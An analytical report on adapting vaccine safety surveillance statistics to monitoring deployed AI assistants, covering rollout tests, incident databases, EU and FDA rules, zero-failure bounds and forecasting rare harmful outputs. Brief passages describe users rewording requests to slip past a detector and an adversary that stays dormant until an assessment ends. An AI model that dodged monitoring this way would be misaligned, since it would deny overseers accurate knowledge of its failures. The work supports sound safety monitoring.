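In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether monthly monitoring would have worked in Korea, which didn't have it. They linked the vaccination records of more than 43 million people to insurance claims and replayed the vaccination campaign month by month, using only the claims that had reached the database by each date. They looked for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), myocarditis and heart attacks. They also included colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that vaccines aren't thought to cause, because a signal for it would have suggested a fault in the method.

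Anaphylaxis produced a signal on April 30, 2021, two months after vaccinations began, but diverticulitis and heart attacks did not produce one. Among people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first dose of a viral vector vaccine, there were nine cases of anaphylaxis when 0.01 were expected, or 900 times the background rate. By the end of the study, the rate in this group was about 41 times the background rate, so the signal was right but the early estimate was a poor measure of the risk.

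The first myocarditis signal came on September 30, 2021, after 11 cases among people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first mRNA dose, compared with about 1.6 expected. This was more than five months before Korea's health agency announced, on March 14, 2022, that mRNA vaccines could cause myocarditis. But doctors in Korea had already heard reports of myocarditis from other countries and may have diagnosed it more readily. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that without those reports, the signal might have been weaker and come later. Claims can also take three to six months to become available, and any extra delay in getting them to analysts would have shortened the five-month lead.

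The researchers ran separate tests for each age group, type of vaccine and dose, without correcting for the number of tests. Some signals were based on only two cases. When they adjusted for the season, two of the anaphylaxis signals disappeared.

Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues monitored 4.1 million vaccinated US children through three insurance databases (*Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, 2024). They tested 15 outcomes every month, with a stricter 1% error rate and a minimum of three cases. Two outcomes produced signals. Myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle or the lining around it) did so in children aged 12 to 17 after the Pfizer vaccine, a link other studies had already established. Seizures produced a new signal in children aged 2 to 4 after the Pfizer vaccine and 2 to 5 after Moderna's.

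The seizure signal depended on the choice of baseline. Hu and colleagues had used rates from 2020, when seizures were unusually rare. Most of the 72 seizures they observed were febrile (set off by fever), and children probably caught fewer infections during the first year of the pandemic. Rates in 2022 were 2.2 to 2.4 times as high as in 2020, and the signal disappeared in all three databases when those rates were the baseline. With 2019 rates, it remained for the Moderna vaccine in two of the three. The 2022 rates seem the fairer comparison because the children mostly had their doses that year, but the 2019 result makes it hard to dismiss the signal completely.

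Both teams chose the lower of the available background rates in at least some of their tests. This makes sense for a first screen, where a missed harm is worse than a false signal, but somebody has to check the signals afterward.

### From a signal to a decision

Researchers first check whether a signal could come from problems in the data. Hu and colleagues looked for duplicate claims and changes in diagnosis codes, and none of their checks raised concerns. They also looked at timing, since cases that a vaccine causes often cluster a certain number of days after the dose. The seizures were spread across the eight-day window, with about a third on the day of vaccination or the day after. Researchers can also read medical records to check whether patients had the condition, a step Yih and colleagues call indispensable.

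With spontaneous reports, reviewers first remove reactions that doctors already know about and those that make no medical sense. Suling and Pigeot say this step saves a lot of work but can also remove a real signal.

If a signal survives, researchers need a controlled study that handles confounding better than the weekly counts do. They can match people who had the condition with similar people who didn't, then compare how many in each group had recently been vaccinated, as in one of the RotaShield studies. Or they can use a self-controlled case series, comparing each patient's risk window with other periods in that patient's life. This keeps lasting differences between people, such as genes or chronic illness, from confounding the comparison, but researchers still have to adjust for age and season. Gandhi and colleagues found that only 6 of 18 recent rapid cycle studies included a more rigorous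 follow-up.

The VSD's monitoring of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox went through the whole sequence, and it appears to have produced the one real signal in the tally of ten. Seizures peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Some increase was expected because the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine also causes seizures. But children who got the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of those who got the older vaccine and the chickenpox vaccine as separate injections (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed the result, and CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months unless parents preferred the combined vaccine. The decision was relatively easy because the safer option protected against the same diseases.

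The active system can also help when reports raise a false or uncertain alarm. Soon after the meningitis vaccine Menactra came out in 2005, VAERS received several reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The VSD was already monitoring the vaccine and found no increase, so vaccination continued. But the number of vaccinated people was still small, so CDC needed a much larger study for a firm answer. The VSD can also be too small to detect very rare harms. The oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, so even if all 10 million people in the VSD received a dose, there would be only about 8 to 13 cases.

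A vaccine can stay in use after a harm is confirmed. Large trials of two newer rotavirus vaccines found no link with intussusception, but monitoring after their release found one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, as NEJM reports. RotaShield, the earlier vaccine, had caused about 10 per 100,000. Health authorities kept the newer vaccines in use against rotavirus, which was killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide when RotaShield left the market.

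## Which methods from medical surveillance work for deployed AI?

Vaccine researchers have to work out from medical records who received a vaccine and when. An AI company already knows who received each version of its product and when, and it can choose at random who gets a new version. This makes the statistics easier than in medicine, but the company usually can't see what happens to users after they close the chat.

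| | Vaccines | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A dose on a known date | Repeated conversations, often daily |
| Denominator (how many could have been harmed) | Vaccinated people in health records | Conversations with each version, in the company's logs |
| Outcome | A diagnosis | A bad response, with any later harm usually unrecorded |
| Background rate | Illness without the vaccine | The old version's failure rate |
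| Comparison group | Unvaccinated people, or the same people at other times | Users assigned at random to the old version |
| Stability | Usually the same product for years | New models and prompts every few weeks or months |
| Who holds the data | Health care organizations and insurers | The company that makes the product |

Self-controlled studies don't work for people who use an assistant every day, because these studies need periods without exposure. Random assignment avoids this problem by giving similar groups of people different versions, but it shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both encourage delusions equally often, the comparison won't detect the harm. Comparing users with non-users would bring back confounding, since distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

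Better statistics can't fix the problem in the last row of the table. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, health care organizations hold the records, so a vaccine's manufacturer can't decide whether anyone looks at them. But an AI company holds the logs, defines the failures, runs the tests and decides what to publish.

### Harm outside the logs

If an assistant recommends a dangerous drug dose, the log shows the advice but usually not whether the user took the drug. To count injuries, someone would have to link chat accounts to medical records.

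Suppose the imaginary service has 10 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 are hospitalized for self-harm each year (an invented rate). Half the users get a new version that raises this rate by 10%. In a year, that group would have 550 admissions and the other group 500. The service would need 3.3 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would have replaced the version long before then. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, ten days of data would be enough, but only if the company could learn of every admission, which most users would probably object to. The Vaccine Safety Datalink limits the intrusion by sharing only counts, but someone would still have to match accounts to patients.

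Counting bad responses is far more practical than counting injuries, because bad responses are more common and the company already has them. But a version of the AI could break the rules in fewer responses and still do more harm, for instance by making people dependent on it.

Unlike diseases, some users respond to surveillance. Someone who wants help with a scam can reword the request until the detector stops flagging it. If half the failures on the imaginary service shifted to wording the detector misses, it would catch half as many, and a control chart would show an improvement.

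### Monitoring one release

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before a medical AI system is deployed. The plan should include the baseline, the alert thresholds, the people responsible, and the conditions for reverting to an earlier version. The imaginary service could write a similar plan before deploying a new model and take most of the steps from rapid cycle analysis.

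1. **Exposure.** The service assigns 10% of its users at random to the new version for four weeks. The other 90% stay on the old one.
2. **Outcomes.** It lists five failures in advance, with a fixed definition and a fixed detector for each. Reviewers confirm the flagged cases without knowing which version wrote them.
3. **Comparison.** It counts each affected user once per outcome. If the versions are equally safe, each affected user has a 10% chance of being in the new group.
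4. **Sequential test.** For each outcome, a bettor starts with \$1 and bets that the new version fails twice as often. The service raises a rate alarm if the wealth reaches \$100.
5. **Follow-up.** An alarm starts a fixed series of checks, with a deadline for each.

If the new version fails twice as often, about 18% of affected users will be in its group. Each affected user in that group multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.82, and each one in the old version's group multiplies it by 0.91. If the versions are equally safe, the bet is fair, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% for each outcome and at most 5% across all five. The test doesn't use a past baseline, so it avoids the mistake that produced the seizure signal in US children.

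Suppose one of the outcomes is dangerous drug advice, which affects one conversation in a million under the old version, and the service finds half the cases. If the new version doubles the rate, the service finds about 55 affected users a day. The alarm would typically come after about 150 affected users, or about three days. If 28 of the first 150 were in the new group, compared with the 15 expected by chance, the bettor would have \$166. A failure ten times rarer would take about four weeks to detect, which is the whole length of the trial.

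The service should also track something the new version can't affect, as the Korean researchers did with diverticulitis. The first message each user sends after assignment would work, because the user writes it before seeing any response. If the two groups' first messages differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the assignment or the logging.

After an alarm, the service first checks for duplicate cases, missing logs and differences in how the detector treats the two versions. It then looks for a language, product or type of request where the cases are concentrated. For the most serious outcomes, it should put users back on the old version before making these checks. CDC postponed RotaShield vaccinations on weak evidence because waiting was unusually safe. An AI company with a working older model is often in the same position, so it can act on weaker evidence than a vaccine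 regulator normally would.

Outsiders can't check a design like this from what AI companies routinely publish. Williams and colleagues reported failure rates before and after several OpenAI releases, but checking the whole design would take much more information.

| Part of the design | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The date of every model and prompt change, and the number of users and conversations per version |
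| Outcomes | Exact definitions, and the detector's error rates on each version |
| Comparison | The method of assignment, and counts for both groups over the same days |
| Sequential test | The threshold, and every outcome tested, including those without an alarm |
| Follow-up | Every alarm, its cause, and what the company did |

The Vaccine Safety Datalink's researchers reported that nine of their ten signals were false, which is equivalent to publishing the last row. A company might hesitate to publish such a tally, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether it has few alarms because its models are safe or because its thresholds are high.

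### Why incident databases can't give rates

Outsiders lack access to company logs, so they often use public incident databases. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the two most prominent are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which collect reports mainly from news and trade media. The AI Incident Database was inspired by incident reporting in aviation, which has helped make flying much safer.

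These databases resemble VAERS, but they miss even more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass through to be counted, and the biases at each stage multiply. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

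If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each stage and another has a 50% chance, about 26% of the first kind and 1.6% of the second reach the database. Equal numbers in the database would then mean that the second kind is actually about 17 times as common. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to reach the database, while gradual harm that the victim never connects with AI is not. AIAAIC's definition, which *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes, requires that an incident "becomes public".

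The databases also don't record how much each system is used, so they can't show how often it fails. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts 39 incidents involving Tesla's systems in the AI Incident Database and 20 involving OpenAI's. These counts don't show whose products are safer without knowing how many miles the cars drove or how many conversations the chatbots had. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products could fail more often, or they could have more users and get more attention from journalists.

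VAERS has no denominators either, but for RotaShield, CDC could fill the gap with dose estimates and hospital records. For an AI model, outsiders usually know neither the number of conversations nor the normal failure rate.

Incident databases are better at revealing kinds of harm that nobody was looking for. A company could add such a harm to its list of outcomes and search its own logs for more cases. Outsiders can't do that search, since they can't analyze reports that developers keep private, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

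### Proposals to copy drug safety

In 2021, Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. It is modeled on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after approval. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* develops the comparison and argues that such monitoring can work even when AI models are opaque. Doctors widely prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and regulators can still monitor those drugs by studying what happens to patients.

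A stronger objection is that a drug has a limited set of approved uses, while a language model can do almost anything. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organizing monitoring around capabilities, such as summarizing, that many tasks share. This could reveal a weakness that causes only a few failures in each of many tasks, but it could also hide a failure confined to one task. Pooling user groups involves the same tradeoff.

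Manufacturers object that new rules would add costs and duplicate existing ones. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they consider the existing controls on medical devices sufficient. That claim is more plausible for a device with one fixed task than for a chatbot whose underlying model can change without the device maker's knowledge.

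### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release according to a written plan (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes such as hiring and credit decisions. Serious incidents include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers must usually report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

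The start date of these duties is less clear. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official text postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so they formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same interpretation for AI in regulated products, whose monitoring duties were originally due to start in August 2027.

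However, the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The monitoring duties therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. It issued draft guidance on incident reports in 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the draft followed broad industry criticism of vague terms in the definition of a serious incident.

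A general-purpose assistant like the imaginary service wouldn't normally be high-risk. If its underlying model is among the most powerful, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", Article 55 applies instead. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes its duty to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the amendment didn't postpone it.

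Incident reports have no denominators either. A doubling in dangerous drug advice might not produce any reports if the company never learns that anyone took the drug. When the same company makes both an AI system and its underlying model, the amendment does let the AI Office demand information, inspect the premises and order the company to keep its data. The office could use these powers to obtain conversation counts, but only to supervise and enforce the Act.

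### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but its approach to monitoring AI performance is still mostly advice. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing this guidance is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved health care AI models included such a plan.

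The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes to a device and the performance it must maintain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan suits planned updates better than changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in the underlying model.

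This question comes from the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's page, the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) lists the paper's ideas for monitoring: repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples, and tracking whether performance gets worse. Some of these may require new legal powers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

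The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. For rare failures, it would be a poor exchange if monitoring meant only reviewing small random samples, which would almost never contain a failure.

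## What does a long run without a failure prove?

A sample with no failures rules out high failure rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ conversations in a row contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-pn}=0.05$ gives $pn=\ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3, so

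$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the imaginary service checked a full day's traffic without mistakes and found no failures, the bound would be 3 in 100 million, or three failures a day.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole operations, but after 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3%.

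The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test it reviews has 2,100. If that test finds no harmful responses, the upper bound on the harmful response rate is 0.14%. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, which are usually much more provocative than ordinary traffic.

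Repeated checking weakens most tests but not the rule of three. If the true failure rate is $p$, the bound is wrong only when the clean run has lasted longer than $3/p$ conversations, and the chance of a run that long is 5% however often anyone checks. The rule no longer applies once a failure occurs. If there is one failure in $n$ conversations at a single check, the bound is about $4.7/n$.

### When most conversations go unchecked

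Suppose one billion conversations pass through the imaginary service in ten days. A judge reads a random 1% of them and catches half of the failures it reads, and human reviewers dismiss any false flags. If nobody confirms a failure, the clean run is much shorter than a billion. Each failure had only a 0.5% chance of being caught, so the evidence is equivalent to 5 million perfectly checked conversations:

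$$\frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000\times0.01\times0.5}=\frac{6}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

That still allows 60 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 600 days without a confirmed failure, or six days if the judge read everything.

The judge's sensitivity is the least reliable number in this calculation. A service with no observed failures has no real cases to measure it on, so its operators have to invent some, and invented cases may be easier to recognize. If the judge would catch only 5% of real cases, the bound is 600 failures a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a drug trial reports none.

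### What did you believe beforehand?

A Bayesian calculation combines the clean run with a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believed about the failure rate beforehand. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), which carries about as much information as seeing $a$ failures in $a+b$ conversations. After $n$ conversations without a failure, it becomes Beta($a$, $b+n$), whose mean is $a/(a+b+n)$.

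This table applies four priors to the imaginary service's 5 million effectively checked conversations.

| Prior | Mean estimate, failures per day | 95% upper bound, failures per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 20 | 60 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 38 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 12 |
| Beta(3, 5 million), based on three failures in a similar check of the old model | 30 | 63 |

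The first three priors are all meant to assume very little, yet their bounds differ by a factor of five. More data usually makes a prior matter less, but a clean run contains no failures to outweigh it.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people should therefore use what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. They choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, which lowers the bound to 0.11%.

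The beta distribution that fits both assumptions, Beta(0.042, 27.96), implies a roughly even chance that the risk is below two in a billion, even though both assumptions sound reasonable. Few doctors would believe that about a drug so similar to one that harms 1.5 patients in 1,000. Anyone who uses an informative prior should check what it implies about very low rates, because a run without failures can't correct the prior at those rates.

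A high estimate isn't always the cautious choice, either, because overestimating a test's false-positive rate makes a possible illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the test's false-positive rate with the rule of three gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead updated a prior based on expert advice with those 13,000 results, used the mean of the updated distribution, and got 5.3%. A service would make the same mistake if it used the upper bound on a detector's false-positive rate to decide that a flag about a weapon wasn't worth reading.

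### Can testing establish extreme reliability?

With the Beta(1, 1) prior, the chance that the next $m$ conversations are also free of failures is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m=n$, this is about one half. A month without a failure therefore gives only about even odds that the next month will also have none, which is far too low for systems that must almost never fail.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aviation requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

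Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it is found, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For the six programs in their data, finding the last bug before the failure rate reached the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving that failures of the whole system are rare enough.

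Their argument is weaker for systems that testers can run much faster than real users do. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same reliability falls to 16 days. AI services have a similar advantage because of their volume. If the imaginary service checked every conversation perfectly for 30 days, a clean result would give a bound of one in a billion, or one failure every ten days. But these are real users, who would suffer any failures that the check discovered. (Extrapolating from the probabilities a model assigns to its responses is a way to estimate rare failures before release.)

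Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, but even all the evidence together often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirements. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still thought the basic message was right, but faster computers had made much longer tests possible. The main doubt by then was often whether the program that marks each test result as right or wrong could be trusted. The second warning seems more relevant to AI services, which have plenty of conversations but imperfect judges.

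They also objected to being cited as the source of a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a partial way out. If $q$ is the probability that software has no serious faults at all, and $r$ is its failure rate per use if it does have some, the chance of surviving $n$ uses is

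$$q+(1-q)(1-r)^n$$

This never falls below $q$, however large $n$ becomes. Engineers who are 99% sure that an aircraft's software has no such faults can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will never fail in this way. They can guard against the remaining 1% chance that it does have them by flying only a few aircraft for six months, then using that experience to justify a larger fleet for the next six.

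A general-purpose assistant is very unlikely to be free of faults, but the argument can work for a particular failure that the company has made nearly impossible. If an agent has no permission to delete files, for example, the permission system is the main reason to be confident that it won't delete them, and a clean run adds little to that confidence. Gradual release is useful either way because it limits the harm while evidence accumulates.

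### Bursts, seasons and updates

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent. Suppose failures on the imaginary service come in bursts of 1,000, because someone posts a harmful prompt online and others copy it. The judge's 1% sample will almost certainly include part of each burst, but the conversations are so alike that the judge flags either all of them or none. If it flags half of the bursts, ten days without a confirmed failure are still consistent with up to six bursts, or 600 failures a day, compared with 60 a day if failures were independent.

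Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, prove that dependence between test results can also, in some cases, make a clean run less reassuring than a run with a few failures. If an assessor suspects that each result tends to repeat the previous one, a long clean run might be a single lucky streak, perhaps because all the inputs were easy. A few isolated failures among many successes would suggest that the test had reached the difficult inputs and that the software usually recovered.

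The mix of traffic also has to stay the same. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define a model's reliability for a particular mix of tasks, since the same model can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about tax returns, which make up 1% of the imaginary service's traffic in summer and 10% in spring. If a clean run in summer can't rule out 60 failures a day, it can't rule out 600 a day in spring. Their method also assumes that each task starts in a new session, so they warn that it doesn't suit long conversations or agents, where one step affects the next.

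A model update replaces the system that produced the clean run. If the imaginary service updates its model every 30 days and restarts the count each time, its 1% sample can never lower the bound below 20 failures a day. Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new model is similar, but keeping all of it assumes that the update did not make failures more common.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a self-driving car's winter record counts toward showing that it is safe in summer. Under their assumptions, which include 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The car itself doesn't change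 in this example, and they leave software updates to future work, so the ratio isn't a guide to how much evidence carries over to a new language model.

Fixing a failure is also an update. Suppose the imaginary service checks every conversation perfectly, and its engineers want an upper bound of one failure a day, which takes 300 million clean conversations. A failure appears after 50 million, and they fix it. If they restart the count, they need another 300 million. If they keep the failure in the count and assume the fix did nothing, they need about 424 million more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an earlier result that keeping the failure is more cautious. Under the simple bounds used here, that is true only when the failure comes early. If it had come after 250 million conversations, keeping it would require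 only 224 million more, compared with 300 million after a restart.

Even a long, perfectly monitored run without a failure cannot rule out an adversary that stays inactive until the run ends. Singh (2026) proves this for any finite assessment in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### Failures that nobody has defined

These bounds apply only to failures that someone has already described. A company that has never seen its assistant help with a nerve agent can still define that failure, build a detector and test it on invented conversations. But no detector exists for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, so sensitivity to it is effectively zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

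Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind without knowing what that kind is. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

Suppose reviewers on the imaginary service read a million random conversations and find 200 failures. They sort these into kinds, and 12 of the kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 12 out of 200, or 6%.

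This works because, if the 200 cases are put in random order, the last one is of a new kind only if no other case shares its kind. Twelve cases meet that condition, and every case is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 12 in 200. The chance that a 201st case would be of a new kind is almost the same.

The reviewers can also divide by the number of conversations instead of the number of failures. Twelve in a million conversations would then contain a new kind of failure, or about 1,200 conversations a day across the service. New kinds of failure can be common in total even though each may be extremely rare.

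The 6% estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any mix of kinds. With 200 cases, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The typical error is much smaller, perhaps two or three points here, but guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 failures.

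If no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is as misleading as concluding from a clean run that failures never happen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the combined probability of all unseen kinds. The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can keep auditing a new model until the remaining risk is small enough.

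A kind of failure that has been seen once may still be poorly understood. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times. A service could use this to estimate how many of its failures belong to kinds with too few cases to test a detector on.

The result also depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into kinds. The estimated chance of a new kind is 100% if they treat every failure as unique, and zero if they label them all "bad response". Reviewers should decide how specific a kind has to be before they start counting. They should also count each user's repeated failures once, because a strange failure that one user triggers twice would otherwise look like a familiar kind.

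### Where the cases come from

Clustering can help with the sorting. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method that groups recordings of robot failures by cause, without predefined groups, and gives each group a name, a description and a frequency. But every recording is already a known failure, so the method can find a new kind only among cases that somebody has noticed. Similarly, a chat service that clustered its user complaints might discover that many users had lost spreadsheet data, but not that the assistant had given users convincing false information.

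Open-ended review can find failures that nobody complained about. A person or a judge reads a conversation and asks whether anything went wrong, without a list of failures to look for. If the conversations are a random sample, the failures found can also be used in a Good–Turing estimate. Complaints are unsuitable for that estimate because some kinds of failure prompt far more of them than others. Sheahan's judges do something close to open-ended review, but they look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, so they could miss bad advice that pleased the user.

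Even in a random sample, reviewers record only what they recognize as a failure. If they mistake flattery for politeness, they could read another million conversations without recording a case of it, and the Good–Turing estimate would keep falling as they saw more repeats of the kinds of failure they do recognize.

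## Can rare failures be forecast from tests before they appear in traffic?

If 1,000 test prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. That bound uses only whether each prompt passed or failed, but testers can learn more from a language model. The model picks each token at random from probabilities it calculates, so a tester can send the same prompt many times and count the bad responses. A tester who can see the probabilities can also multiply them to get the chance of a particular response, even one the model has never given.

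Repeated sampling finds failures that a single attempt misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

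### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a bad response. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. A larger deployment will include prompts with higher elicitation probabilities than those in a small test, and the researchers forecast how much higher.

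They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and one in 100,000 has a score of −2.44. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls along a straight line:

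$$\ln(\text{share of prompts scoring above }\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts is the score at which the share is $1/n$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is one in 100,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. For simplicity, the line in this example passes through those two points instead of being fitted to the ten highest.

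| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.26 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |

Small errors in the test cause larger errors in the forecast the further the line is extended. If the highest measured probability had been half as large, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been one in 14,000.

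### How accurate were the forecasts?

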